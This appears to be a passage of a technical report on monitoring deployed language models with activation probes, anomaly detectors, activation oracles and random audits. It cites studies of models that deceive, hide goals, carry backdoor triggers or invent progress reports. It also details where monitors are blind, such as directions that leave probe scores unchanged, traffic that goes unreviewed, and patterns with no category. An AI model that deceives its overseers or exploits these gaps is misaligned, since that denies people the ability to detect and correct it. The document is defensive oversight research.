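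An activation with 5,376 numbers has 5,375 independent directions that leave a linear probe's score unchanged. The usual measure of overlap between two directions is their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The overlapping pattern in the table has a cosine of 0.8 with the probe's weights. A random direction in 5,376 dimensions typically has a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.014.

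Accidental overlap is more likely in practice because real activations don't vary equally in all directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that the variation in their data was concentrated in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. If the variation were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the typical overlap would be about 0.1.

More complex probes, such as the polynomial ones that Oldfield and colleagues built, respond to combinations of directions. But they are still trained only to separate the labelled classes, so nothing in their training makes them respond to other patterns.

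### Transfer from one kind of deception to another

Researchers have tested transfer most thoroughly with deception. They usually train a probe on conversations in which they told the model to be honest or to lie, then test it on conversations in which the model deceives without being told to. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in 2025 with scenarios such as insider trading. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes their work and tests transfer in both directions.

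Ying and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed on two kinds of lie. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the user's expectations.

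On both, the AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the second kind of lie scored only about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, so it usually ranked true and false statements the wrong way round. But one probe trained on all the data worked on every kind, which shows that the activations did contain a shared direction that training on a single kind of statement had failed to find.

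The overlap between two probes predicts this transfer almost perfectly if it takes into account how the activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which gives more influence to directions in which activations vary a lot. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, to calculate it, a developer needs labelled examples to train a probe for the new target. The developer can therefore use it to explain why a probe missed a known pattern, but not to predict whether the probe will catch an unknown one.

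Training a model further can also weaken transfer. Before Llama-70B was trained as a chat assistant, probes for ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on lies that agreed with the user. After that training, the AUROC was 0.62.

It is hard to say what a deception probe detects. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for 16 types of deception. Only 8 of them ranked among the three best probes for their own type, while many probes detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery. The probes may partly respond to a general sign of deceptive intent, which would help them detect new kinds of deception but not unrelated patterns.

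### From false statements to sabotage

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a statement that contradicted something established earlier. In most of these, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant answers yes or no. Very few involved realistic use of a frontier model.

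The researchers then tested the probes on agents that had secretly received a second, harmful task. After each action, the system appended a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, then compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". A large difference suggested that "No" was false.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another. The strongest text monitors, which were given the agents' actions but not their reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. At a false positive rate of 1% on the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so a deployed probe might do somewhat worse.

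More training data kept improving the results, up to the full set of about 153,000 conversations. This suggests that training on varied examples of a broad target is a practical way to cover related patterns. But the developers still had to anticipate sabotage, because the follow-up question was about it. On the second set of tasks, which had longer sessions, general questions caused false alarms, so the researchers asked directly about a "hidden side task".

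An AUROC close to 1 is also weak evidence that the probe would perform well when its target is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks, with attacks making up 2% of sessions, it raised 12 false alarms for each real one. It flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of hard negatives. The probes from Hollinsworth and colleagues rank cases much better. But if one step in 1,000 were sabotage, a probe with a 1% false positive rate would raise about ten false alarms for each real case, even if it caught every case. The researchers warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

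### Measuring distance from ordinary traffic

*Anomaly detection* needs no examples of the target. The developer records activations from ordinary traffic and flags anything far from them. A simple measure divides each number's distance from its average by its usual spread, then combines the results:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average of the $i$-th number in ordinary traffic and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. In the two-number example, suppose the averages are (1, 1) and both standard deviations are 1. The perpendicular pattern moves the activation to (4, −3), so $D = \sqrt{9+16} = 5$. The detector flags this easily, even though the probe's score didn't change. But a harmless request in a rare language might move the activation to (−3, −2), which is also 5 away from the average, so distance alone can't distinguish it from the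 perpendicular pattern.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) applies this idea to how the activation changes from each layer to the next. Its detector needs only 200 ordinary examples and slows the model by less than 0.1%. The paper tests the detector on four open models in which hidden triggers, planted during training, caused misbehaviour. On average, it missed between 0.7% and 4.2% of the triggered prompts, depending on the model. These averages exclude two cases in which the planted behaviour also appeared on ordinary prompts. In those cases, the detector missed 77% of triggered prompts.

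The detector also flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of harmless prompts. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million exchanges a day, that would mean at least 12 million false alarms a day. The developer can't fix this by choosing a much stricter threshold, because 200 examples are too few to set one. For instance, a false positive rate of 0.05% corresponds to a tenth of one example.

Whether the detector flags something depends heavily on the surrounding text. Min and colleagues inserted malicious code into material the models were working on. The detector flagged all of the code in emails, where code is out of place, but on Llama-3-8B it flagged only 43% in programming questions. An unanticipated pattern would likewise be hard to detect if it looked like normal variation in the traffic.

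Using more structure improves anomaly detection, but not enough to replace a trained probe. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) converts activations into sparse-autoencoder features, groups safe examples into clusters, and measures how far a new example is from the nearest cluster, using only the features active most often. On six models, its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. On Ministral 8B, anomaly detection ranked a safe example as more suspicious than an unsafe one 8.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the probe.

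Chen and colleagues report nearly optimal results when they calibrated such detectors with a small amount of unsafe data, about 1%. This is useful for a rare pattern that the developer has already found, but a developer has no data to calibrate with for a pattern nobody has thought of.

The results are less encouraging when the anomaly is a change in how the model reaches its answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard questions containing either group of names. No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, every average detection score outside arithmetic was below 0.8, and many were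 close to chance.

Part of the apparent success in an earlier version came from the names used. All normal examples contained "Alice" and all faulty ones "Bob", so a detector could do well by recognising an unfamiliar name. When the researchers used 16 names of each type, detection became harder on most tasks. A live detector could likewise flag a new customer's product names just because they are unfamiliar.

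*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a whole second model as the reference. It trains the reference to reproduce the monitored model's activations on ordinary prompts, so that their activations should differ most where the monitored model does something hidden. The training takes about as much computation as a short fine-tuning run. In live monitoring, the reference would also have to process every prompt, which takes far more computation than running a probe.

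A developer can run an anomaly detector alongside a trained one. *MechAudit-40* (2026) allots each detector half of the permitted false positives, which keeps the combined rate within the limit even if their errors never overlap. With a limit of 0.05%, each detector gets 0.025%. This widens coverage but lowers recall on the known target. The limit holds only while traffic resembles the harmless examples used to set the thresholds.

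### Feature banks and combinable rules

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so some of them may represent patterns that no developer thought to look for. The autoencoders in *GateWatch* have 16,384 features at each of 42 layers, or nearly 690,000 in total. If each feature raised a false alarm on only one exchange in a million, together they would produce about 0.7 false alarms per exchange, so someone must choose which features matter.

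A program can make that choice if it has labeled examples. GateWatch compares how often each feature is active in positive and negative examples, keeps the features with the largest differences and combines them into a short rule. Across 24 tasks, its rules used 3.8 features on average and were 80.5% accurate. A probe on all 16,384 features of one layer reached 81.7%, and the best probe on raw activations reached 83.8%.

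GateWatch's rules could use every layer and token, while the other probes used only one layer at the last token. When the rules were restricted in the same way, their accuracy fell to 74.0%. GateWatch also cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which probes on sparse-autoencoder features did not consistently outperform probes on raw activations across 113 datasets.

The rules did best on tasks where the answer depended on which concepts appeared in the text, such as spam detection. They beat the full feature probe by 2.6 percentage points on these tasks, but trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks that depended on relationships between sentences or concepts. The largest deficit was 14.1 points, on a test of truthful answers.

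Selecting a few features can also make different examples indistinguishable. In one task, 95% of examples had the same values on the eight selected features as an example with the opposite label. With 128 features, the share fell to 0.2%. A rule that uses few features can therefore miss a new pattern even if the full set of features represents it.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains one detector to recognise 23 labelled elements, such as making a threat, building trust or posing as a human, using 300 examples of each. Rules then combine the detector's outputs. For example, a rule for tax scams requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. The developer can add rules for new combinations without retraining the detector.

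On nine kinds of misuse, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and almost no false alarms on closely related harmless conversations. It added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model took per token, or about 0.7%. But it flagged 8.8% of the conversations in UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. The related conversations had come from the same language model as the misuse examples, so results on them poorly predicted false alarms on other traffic.

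GAVEL can therefore help detect an unexpected combination of familiar elements. In one test, a model inserted self-promotion into medical advice. A rule combining trust-building with healthcare caught 73% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4 working from the text. But Rozenfeld and colleagues had to know what they were looking for to write the rule. Detecting a pattern outside the list of elements would require new examples and training.

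### Turning activations into text

An *activation oracle* is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A developer can use it to ask about something that no probe exists for. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Activation Oracles* with a model trained to help users guess a secret word without saying it. From the activations, the oracle identified both the model's goal and the word. Training oracles on more varied tasks improved their performance on unfamiliar ones.

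An oracle's answers can be vague or wrong. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data, supplied activations from more layers and strengthened the signal. The oracles' overall score rose from 0.24 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance, but they still frequently invented details.

One remedy is to ask several times and keep only consistent answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers and required at least eight to agree, 94.3% of the accepted answers were correct, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. Out of 1,000 cases, a developer would get about 183 correct answers, 11 wrong ones and 806 cases with no accepted answer.

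An oracle can also answer correctly without revealing anything that the text doesn't. Activations contain a lot of information about nearby words, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that. Bauer and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the oracle on questions about later reasoning that are hard to answer from the earlier text alone. They also point out that a developer can often learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

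Oracles require too much computation for a first stage, because a language model has to generate text for every answer. A developer also has to ask the right question. Bauer and colleagues consider "natural language autoencoders" promising because they produce explanations of activations without labelled questions. That would help a developer who doesn't know what to ask, but someone would still have to search the explanations for anything important.

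### Self-modelling activity as a test case

*Self-modelling activity* means activations that represent the model itself, its state or its situation. The term implies nothing about consciousness. A developer might monitor this activity because a model could behave differently when it represents itself as being tested, or could misreport its goals. Researchers have detected specific examples, mostly ones they had created themselves.

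In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the vector for a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, identified the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. Lindsey could check each answer because he knew when he had inserted a concept. An operator monitoring live traffic has no such record to check answers against, and natural patterns may differ from inserted ones.

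A model's representation of being tested is closer to what a developer might monitor. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) showed that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could separate evaluation prompts from prompts in real use. However, the two kinds of prompt also differ in wording, so a probe might respond to artificial-looking text instead of the model's representation of being tested.

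Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing identical text. They tested eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was false for one and true for the other. With the written reasoning removed, a monitor that had only the text could not have told the denials apart, but the probe flagged 94% of the false ones and 3% of the true ones.

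The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting, so success seems to depend on the probe and its training data. Comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting or denying a falsehood worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

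One of the eight models had a hidden goal of steering users towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt identified them as business customers. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%. When the model denied the goal to other users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not "believe" it has the goal in those conversations. A monitor could therefore miss a goal whenever the circumstances that activate it are absent.

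Transfer was much weaker in another test involving a model's knowledge about itself. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers, includes a set in which models misreport what they know about hazardous subjects. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that one of the benchmark's three probes, trained on the benchmark itself, detected these lies, but the two with more general training did not.

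### No label and no base rate

To turn these experiments into a production monitor, a developer would first have to decide what counts as self-modelling. A model may represent itself when it writes "as an AI", estimates how much text it can still process, or works out whether a user is testing it. The first two are ordinary parts of its work. A broad definition might lead the monitor to flag most exchanges, while a narrow one might apply to only one exchange in a million.

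Existing datasets have narrower labels. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a model must convince the user of something false about itself, for instance that it is human. GAVEL's "posing as a human" is similar. Both label claims the model makes about itself, which a text monitor can often detect, rather than representations that have no effect on the reply.

Researchers can't reliably create a particular internal representation just by asking a model for it. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), models told to lie failed to do so in 29% to 41% of examples, depending on the model's size. The researchers could find these failures by comparing the answers with known facts. If someone told a model to think about its own situation, there would be no comparable answer to check.

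Without reliable labels, a developer can't measure the false positive rate, because no exchanges are known to lack the pattern. The flag rate on live traffic can't replace these labels, because the developer still wouldn't know how common the pattern is.

### Confirming an alarm when the text shows nothing

The cascades in earlier sections depend on a second stage with better evidence than the first. A text classifier supplies that evidence when the target is a request for help with a weapon. But if an internal pattern leaves no trace in the text, the classifier cannot distinguish real alarms from false ones.

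In the earlier illustration, the first stage flagged 950 real cases and about 50,000 false ones. Suppose the text classifier then dismisses 99% of each group. About 10 real cases and 500 false ones remain, so precision is still 1.9%, but recall has fallen from 95% to about 1%. Human reviewers reading the same text would also have difficulty telling the real cases from the false ones.

The second stage doesn't have to use text. Another probe, an activation oracle or a follow-up question to the model could confirm the alarm. How much this would help depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the second monitor is to confirm a real alarm than a false one. A ratio of 100 would raise precision from 1.9% to 65%, while a ratio of 2 would raise it only to 3.7%.

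A second probe on the same activations may have a low ratio because it is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found that tasks that were easy for one anomaly detector were usually easy for the others, even when the detectors used different features. A developer could choose probes with different training data or layers, but would need labelled alarms to measure how independent their errors are.

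Activation oracles have had some success in this role. Hollinsworth and colleagues used them to investigate the hidden-goal model on which their probe did worst. The oracles and several other tests supported the explanation that the model didn't represent itself as having the goal in those conversations. When the researchers added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

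The reply depends on this kind of cross-check, but the investigation covered only one model, whose hidden goal the researchers already knew. It didn't measure how often an oracle would confirm a false alarm on live traffic. The 94.3% precision from the secret-word task doesn't measure this rate either, because every model in the test had a secret word to find. If an oracle works by reconstructing the text, its answer adds nothing that a text classifier couldn't have provided.

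Asking the monitored model takes fewer resources, and the good results from using its own answer probabilities suggest that this can work. But it depends on the model representing its own state accurately. If the alarm concerns a state that the model doesn't connect with the question, the answer may be no more informative than the original reply.

A developer could also change the suspicious activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This would test whether the pattern has any effect, which matters more for safety than whether two detectors agree. But a pattern can be easy to detect without controlling what the model does. When Ying and colleagues adjusted activations along a direction that identified truth across many subjects, the model became slightly worse at favouring correct answers. Adjusting them along directions specific to one subject had the intended effect. So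 an alarm could still be correct even if the intervention fails.

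## How much review does it take to find a rare pattern nobody had in mind?

To have a 95% chance of finding a pattern that occurs in one exchange in ten million, a developer has to review about 30 million randomly chosen exchanges. That assumes the reviewer, usually a language model, recognises the pattern every time. If it recognises only one case in five, the developer has to review about 150 million. A large service could do this in a month. But if the reviewer wrongly flags one exchange in a thousand, it would produce about 150,000 false reports.

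### Two routes to the reviewer

In a cascade with a random audit, an exchange can reach the reviewer in two ways. The probe escalates a share $e$ of all traffic, and the audit adds a random share $s$ of the rest. If the probe is blind to a pattern, exchanges with the pattern score like any others, so the probe escalates them at the ordinary rate. The chance that one of them reaches the reviewer is

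$$q = e + (1-e)\,s$$

When $e$ and $s$ are both 5%, this chance is 9.75%, about twice what it is without an audit. In the earlier example, where the classifier adds 20% to the cost of serving, the audit raises the cascade's total added cost from 1.2% to 2.15%.

The reviewer also has to recognise the pattern, which happens with probability $r$. The chance of finding a given occurrence is then $rq$, and the chance of finding at least one of $n$ independent occurrences is $1-(1-rq)^n$.

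The two routes may need separate values of $r$, because a developer can ask the reviewer different questions about escalated and audited exchanges. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), the cascades that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published both target only misuse. Suppose a reviewer that looks for help with weapons receives an exchange in which the model misreports its own state. The reviewer will correctly answer that the exchange does not involve weapons and miss the pattern, so its $r$ is close to zero.

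Reviewing more traffic doesn't help enough when $r$ is small. If $r$ is 0.1% and the audit covers 5% of traffic, the pattern must occur about 59,900 times for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. At ten occurrences a day, that takes 16 years. Reviewing all traffic would cost 20 times as much and still take 300 days.

OpenAI's reviewer receives a random 5% of the traffic that the company's probes pass and looks more broadly for deception and unauthorised actions. On the frontier training runs and Codex traffic that skip the probes, $q$ is 1 wherever the reviewer runs, so it can miss a pattern there only by failing to recognise it.

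### How well can a reviewer recognise the unexpected?

Nobody can measure $r$ for a pattern that nobody has thought of, but some experiments come close. When OpenAI's monitor did not have the relevant category of misbehaviour in its instructions, it assigned fewer than half of the serious cases to the level where human review mainly begins. Those cases were still familiar kinds of misbehaviour, so recognition of a new kind could be lower.

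In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) gave reasoning models past ChatGPT conversations without telling them which failures to look for. The models found, for example, an assistant that promised to work in the background and then invented progress reports. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 outperformed the older o3, which outperformed o1. Sheahan concludes that o1, released about a year earlier, wasn't capable enough for this kind of audit.

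A stronger reviewer is also more expensive. The number of reviews a developer needs is proportional to $1/r$, so the cost per find is proportional to the price of one review divided by $r$. A reviewer that costs a tenth as much and recognises half as many cases would find the pattern at a fifth of the cost. With the same error rate, it would also raise twice as many false reports per find, and it would be useless for patterns too subtle for it to recognise. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI gives no figures and attributes part of the difference to instructions it had optimised for Sol.

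The developer would need a reviewer that works on activations, such as an activation oracle, to find a pattern that leaves no trace in the text.

### One event in ten million

Take the illustrative service with 100 million exchanges a day, and suppose that ten of them contain the pattern. The audit covers 5% of traffic, or about 5 million exchanges a day. For simplicity, assume that the escalated exchanges contribute nothing, because the reviewer checks those only for weapons, and ignore the slight reduction from auditing only what the probe passed. Each occurrence then has a chance $rs$ of discovery, and the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one find is

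$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-rs)}$$

If the reviewer wrongly reports 0.1% of the exchanges it checks, the results are:

| Recognition $r$ | Occurrences needed | Time | Exchanges reviewed | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 6 days | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 20% | 299 | 30 days | 150 million | 150,000 |
| 0.1% | 59,900 | 16 years | 30 billion | 30 million |

The audit share affects how long the search takes but hardly changes the number of reviews required, which is about $3/(br)$ for a base rate $b$. Doubling the audit share to 10% would halve the number of days and double the daily cost.

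The false reports may be the harder problem. The audit raises 5,000 of them a day and samples a real event only once every two days on average. At ten minutes per report, checking them all would take more than 100 eight-hour shifts a day. OpenAI has already had to limit its alerts for this reason. According to Diario TI, only alerts on its frontier training runs can wake an engineer at night, and alerts on internal Codex traffic are switched off.

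Audit reports can usually wait, so a developer can group similar ones and have a person check each group. Sheahan's method has models cluster the problems they find. But a group has to be large enough for people to notice it. If that takes ten reports, a 95% chance of discovering the pattern requires 157 million reviews with perfect recognition. Those reviews would take 31 days, compared with 6 days if one report were enough.

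### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the audit finds nothing. If the pattern's true rate is $p$, the chance that $N$ random exchanges contain no example is $(1-p)^N$, which is very close to $e^{-pN}$ for a small $p$ (here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). This chance falls to 5% when $pN = \ln 20$, or almost exactly 3. After $N$ clean samples, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that

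$$p < \frac{3}{N}$$

This is the *rule of three*. It assumes the reviewer would recognise every case of the pattern. If the reviewer recognises only a share $r$ of cases, the limit becomes $3/(rN)$. "Clean" also means someone has checked the reviewer's reports and found them all false.

If 5 million reviews in one day turn up no cases, the rate is at most one in 1.7 million, which still allows up to 60 cases a day. After 30 such days, the limit is 2 cases a day if every reviewed case is recognized and 10 if only 20% are. The pattern in the example occurs 10 times a day, so with 20% recognition the developer could only just rule it out after a month.

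An operator can claim that, over a certain period, any pattern its reviewer would recognise occurred in less than a stated share of the traffic it sampled, but it can't claim that the model has no unknown problems. The limit applies to each pattern separately. If ten patterns each exceed the limit and have a 5% chance of being absent from the sample, the chance that at least one is absent can be far above 5%.

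Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated an upper limit on how often any new type of misbehaviour occurred for GPT-5.4. Their automated audit of about 700,000 items from ChatGPT traffic found no new types. They assumed that there were at most ten and that the audit would find any that appeared at least ten times. They then calculated, with 95% confidence, that no new type occurred in more than 0.00286% of traffic, or one in 35,000.

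At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. With ten types, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The rule of three would give a limit of one in 233,000, because it assumes that a single case is enough. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, a pattern slightly rarer than one in 35,000 could still occur more than 2,800 times a day.

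Little evidence supports the assumption about recognition. Williams and colleagues tested it on one past failure, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The audit would have found this before release, but calculator hacking was relatively common, and the researchers call the evidence limited.

Their claim also covers only the traffic they could sample, which excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from employees, enterprise customers, the API and Codex. Traffic can also be missed by accident. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026, because the monitor didn't check the points at which agents summarised their earlier work. A pattern that occurred mainly in missed traffic could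 be common and still not appear in the sample.

A developer can run the same kind of audit before release by replaying old conversations and letting the new model write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) limits this method to behaviors that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them. The replay can also misestimate rates. For GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and live systems, so finding no failures in a replay is weaker evidence than finding none in a sample of live traffic.

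### Reviewing unusual traffic more often

A developer can spend the same 5 million daily reviews less evenly. Suppose an anomaly detector ranks all exchanges by how unusual they are. The developer reviews the top 1%, which is 1 million exchanges, and spreads the other 4 million reviews at random over the remaining 99 million. The benefit depends on how many of the events are in the top 1%:

| Share of events in the unusual 1% | Chance that an event is reviewed | Occurrences needed |
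|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 73 |
| 1%, as for ordinary traffic | 5.0% | 59 |
| 10% | 13.6% | 21 |
| 30% | 32.8% | 8 |

These figures again assume perfect recognition. If the detector has no relation to the pattern, the developer loses nothing. In the worst case the search takes about a quarter longer, but the possible gain is much larger. The anomaly detectors in the previous section raised far too many false alarms to be used for refusing requests, but this matters much less when the detector only chooses what to review. The developer should keep the random part of the review, because without it any pattern outside the top 1% would never reach the reviewer.

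To estimate how common the pattern is, the developer has to correct for the uneven sampling. The audit reviews only one in 25 exchanges in the random part, so each event found there counts as about 25. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest combining uneven sampling with this correction.

Reviewers can also choose conversations by how users react. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Concentrating on those conversations would modestly reduce the work, roughly halving the number of reviews for a typical violation, but it wouldn't help reviewers find failures that leave the user content.

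Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful outputs more often, and use them to estimate how often the original would produce such outputs. This takes fewer samples than sampling the original model until it fails. But someone has to decide how the altered versions should be unsafe, so the method seems better suited to measuring a known harm than to discovering a new one.

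### Exchanges or whole users

Some patterns can be recognised only by looking at several exchanges together. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

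If the audit picks 5% of exchanges independently, it picks both halves of such a pair 0.25% of the time, and the reviewer still has to receive them together. If the audit instead picks 5% of users and reviews everything they do, it has a 5% chance of covering the pair, which is 20 times as high.

Sampling users is worse than sampling exchanges when one user accounts for many occurrences. If the pattern appears 59 times in one account, an audit of a random 5% of exchanges has a 95% chance of including at least one occurrence, but an audit of a random 5% of users has only a 5% chance of including that account. The developer can reduce this problem by auditing a different 5% of users each day. This would cover every user within 20 days, but it could still miss a pattern that appears only briefly between two checks.

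By the same reasoning, a developer that runs a few especially risky workloads can review those completely and randomly sample the rest, as OpenAI does with its frontier training runs.

### Searching past traffic with a new probe

Random review is most useful for finding the first few examples. Once the developer has these, it can train a probe for the pattern and run it on stored traffic. Suppose the service keeps 30 days of text, or 3 billion exchanges, of which 300 contain the pattern. A new probe with a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would flag 90 real cases and 30,000 false ones. About one in 330 flagged exchanges would contain the pattern, compared with one in ten million exchanges picked at random.

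Such a search could show when the pattern began, which users it affected and whether it did any harm. The 90 real cases would also help train a better probe.

Getting enough examples to train the first version of the probe is difficult. At a recognition rate of 20%, the audit finds one case every ten days on average, or about three a month. McKenzie and colleagues had 16 positive cases even in the small set they used to adapt an existing probe. The developer would probably have to write artificial examples based on the few real ones, and the probe might then learn to recognise the style of the artificial examples instead of the pattern.

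### Keeping activations or keeping text

A probe needs activations, so the developer must either have stored them or compute them again from the text. Storing them takes a great deal of space. A model with 8,192 numbers per activation, at two bytes each, produces 16,384 bytes per token at every layer. For a trillion tokens, one layer takes up

$$8{,}192 \times 2 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{16}\ \text{bytes}$$

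or about 16 petabytes (16 million gigabytes). The text itself needs only about 4 terabytes at four bytes per token, or one four-thousandth as much. If each exchange has 1,000 tokens, the illustrative service produces a trillion tokens in ten days, so one layer for 30 days would fill 49 petabytes. All 80 layers of a model such as Llama-3.3-70B would need 80 times that.

Recomputing the activations means running the stored text through the model again. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this takes about 140 billion operations per token, or $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ for a trillion tokens. If each accelerator performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, 1,000 of them would finish in about four days. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the search would cost about $190,000. Storing the 16 petabytes of activations instead, at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, would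 cost about $330,000 a month.

On these assumptions, recomputing all layers once is cheaper than storing a single layer for a month, and the developer can run many new probes in one pass. Cunningham and colleagues also recomputed activations when they trained their probes.

A developer could still keep activations for part of the traffic. Storing one layer's activations for the 5% in the audit would take 0.8 petabytes per trillion tokens of total traffic. Storing one average activation per exchange would cut the storage for all traffic from 16 petabytes to 16 terabytes, but averaging could hide short passages.

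To recompute the activations, the developer needs the same model and all the text it processed, including its instructions, hidden reasoning and tool results. If any of these are missing, the recomputed activations will differ from the originals. A developer that regularly replaces its models therefore has to keep the old weights for at least as long as it keeps the traffic.

### How long developers may keep the text

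Anthropic has required retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models since 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a period of 30 days, after which the company deletes them unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The exception for flagged traffic helps with known kinds of misuse, but the systems probably didn't flag an unanticipated pattern, so its early examples are deleted after 30 days. In the illustration with 20% recognition, the search may take the full 30 days to find its first case, and by then the developer is already losing the oldest traffic.

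The rules also bar Anthropic's staff from reading these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system logs each access. A random audit of all retained traffic would therefore have to rely mainly on software.

Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found even 30 days of retention difficult to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the customer-held storage system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic, which the customer can encrypt with its own keys. The cloud provider charges the customer for storing, reading and transferring the data. Those charges are affordable for text because it is small, but they wouldn't be for petabytes of activations.

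The system entered public beta in November 2026. Help Net Security reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations, and that they don't use the data to train models or classifiers. Anthropic could presumably add a new automated check to the rolling window. But if that check found the first real examples of an unknown pattern, these terms would prevent the company from training a probe on them.

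OpenAI offers eligible API customers zero data retention, which means it keeps no prompts or replies after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an addition, Private Safety Processing, that looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but not the content, unless the customer chooses to share it.

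This arrangement works for risks that already have a category. A pattern nobody had in mind has no category, so the system might misclassify it or not report it. OpenAI would then depend on the customer to notice something odd and send the conversation.
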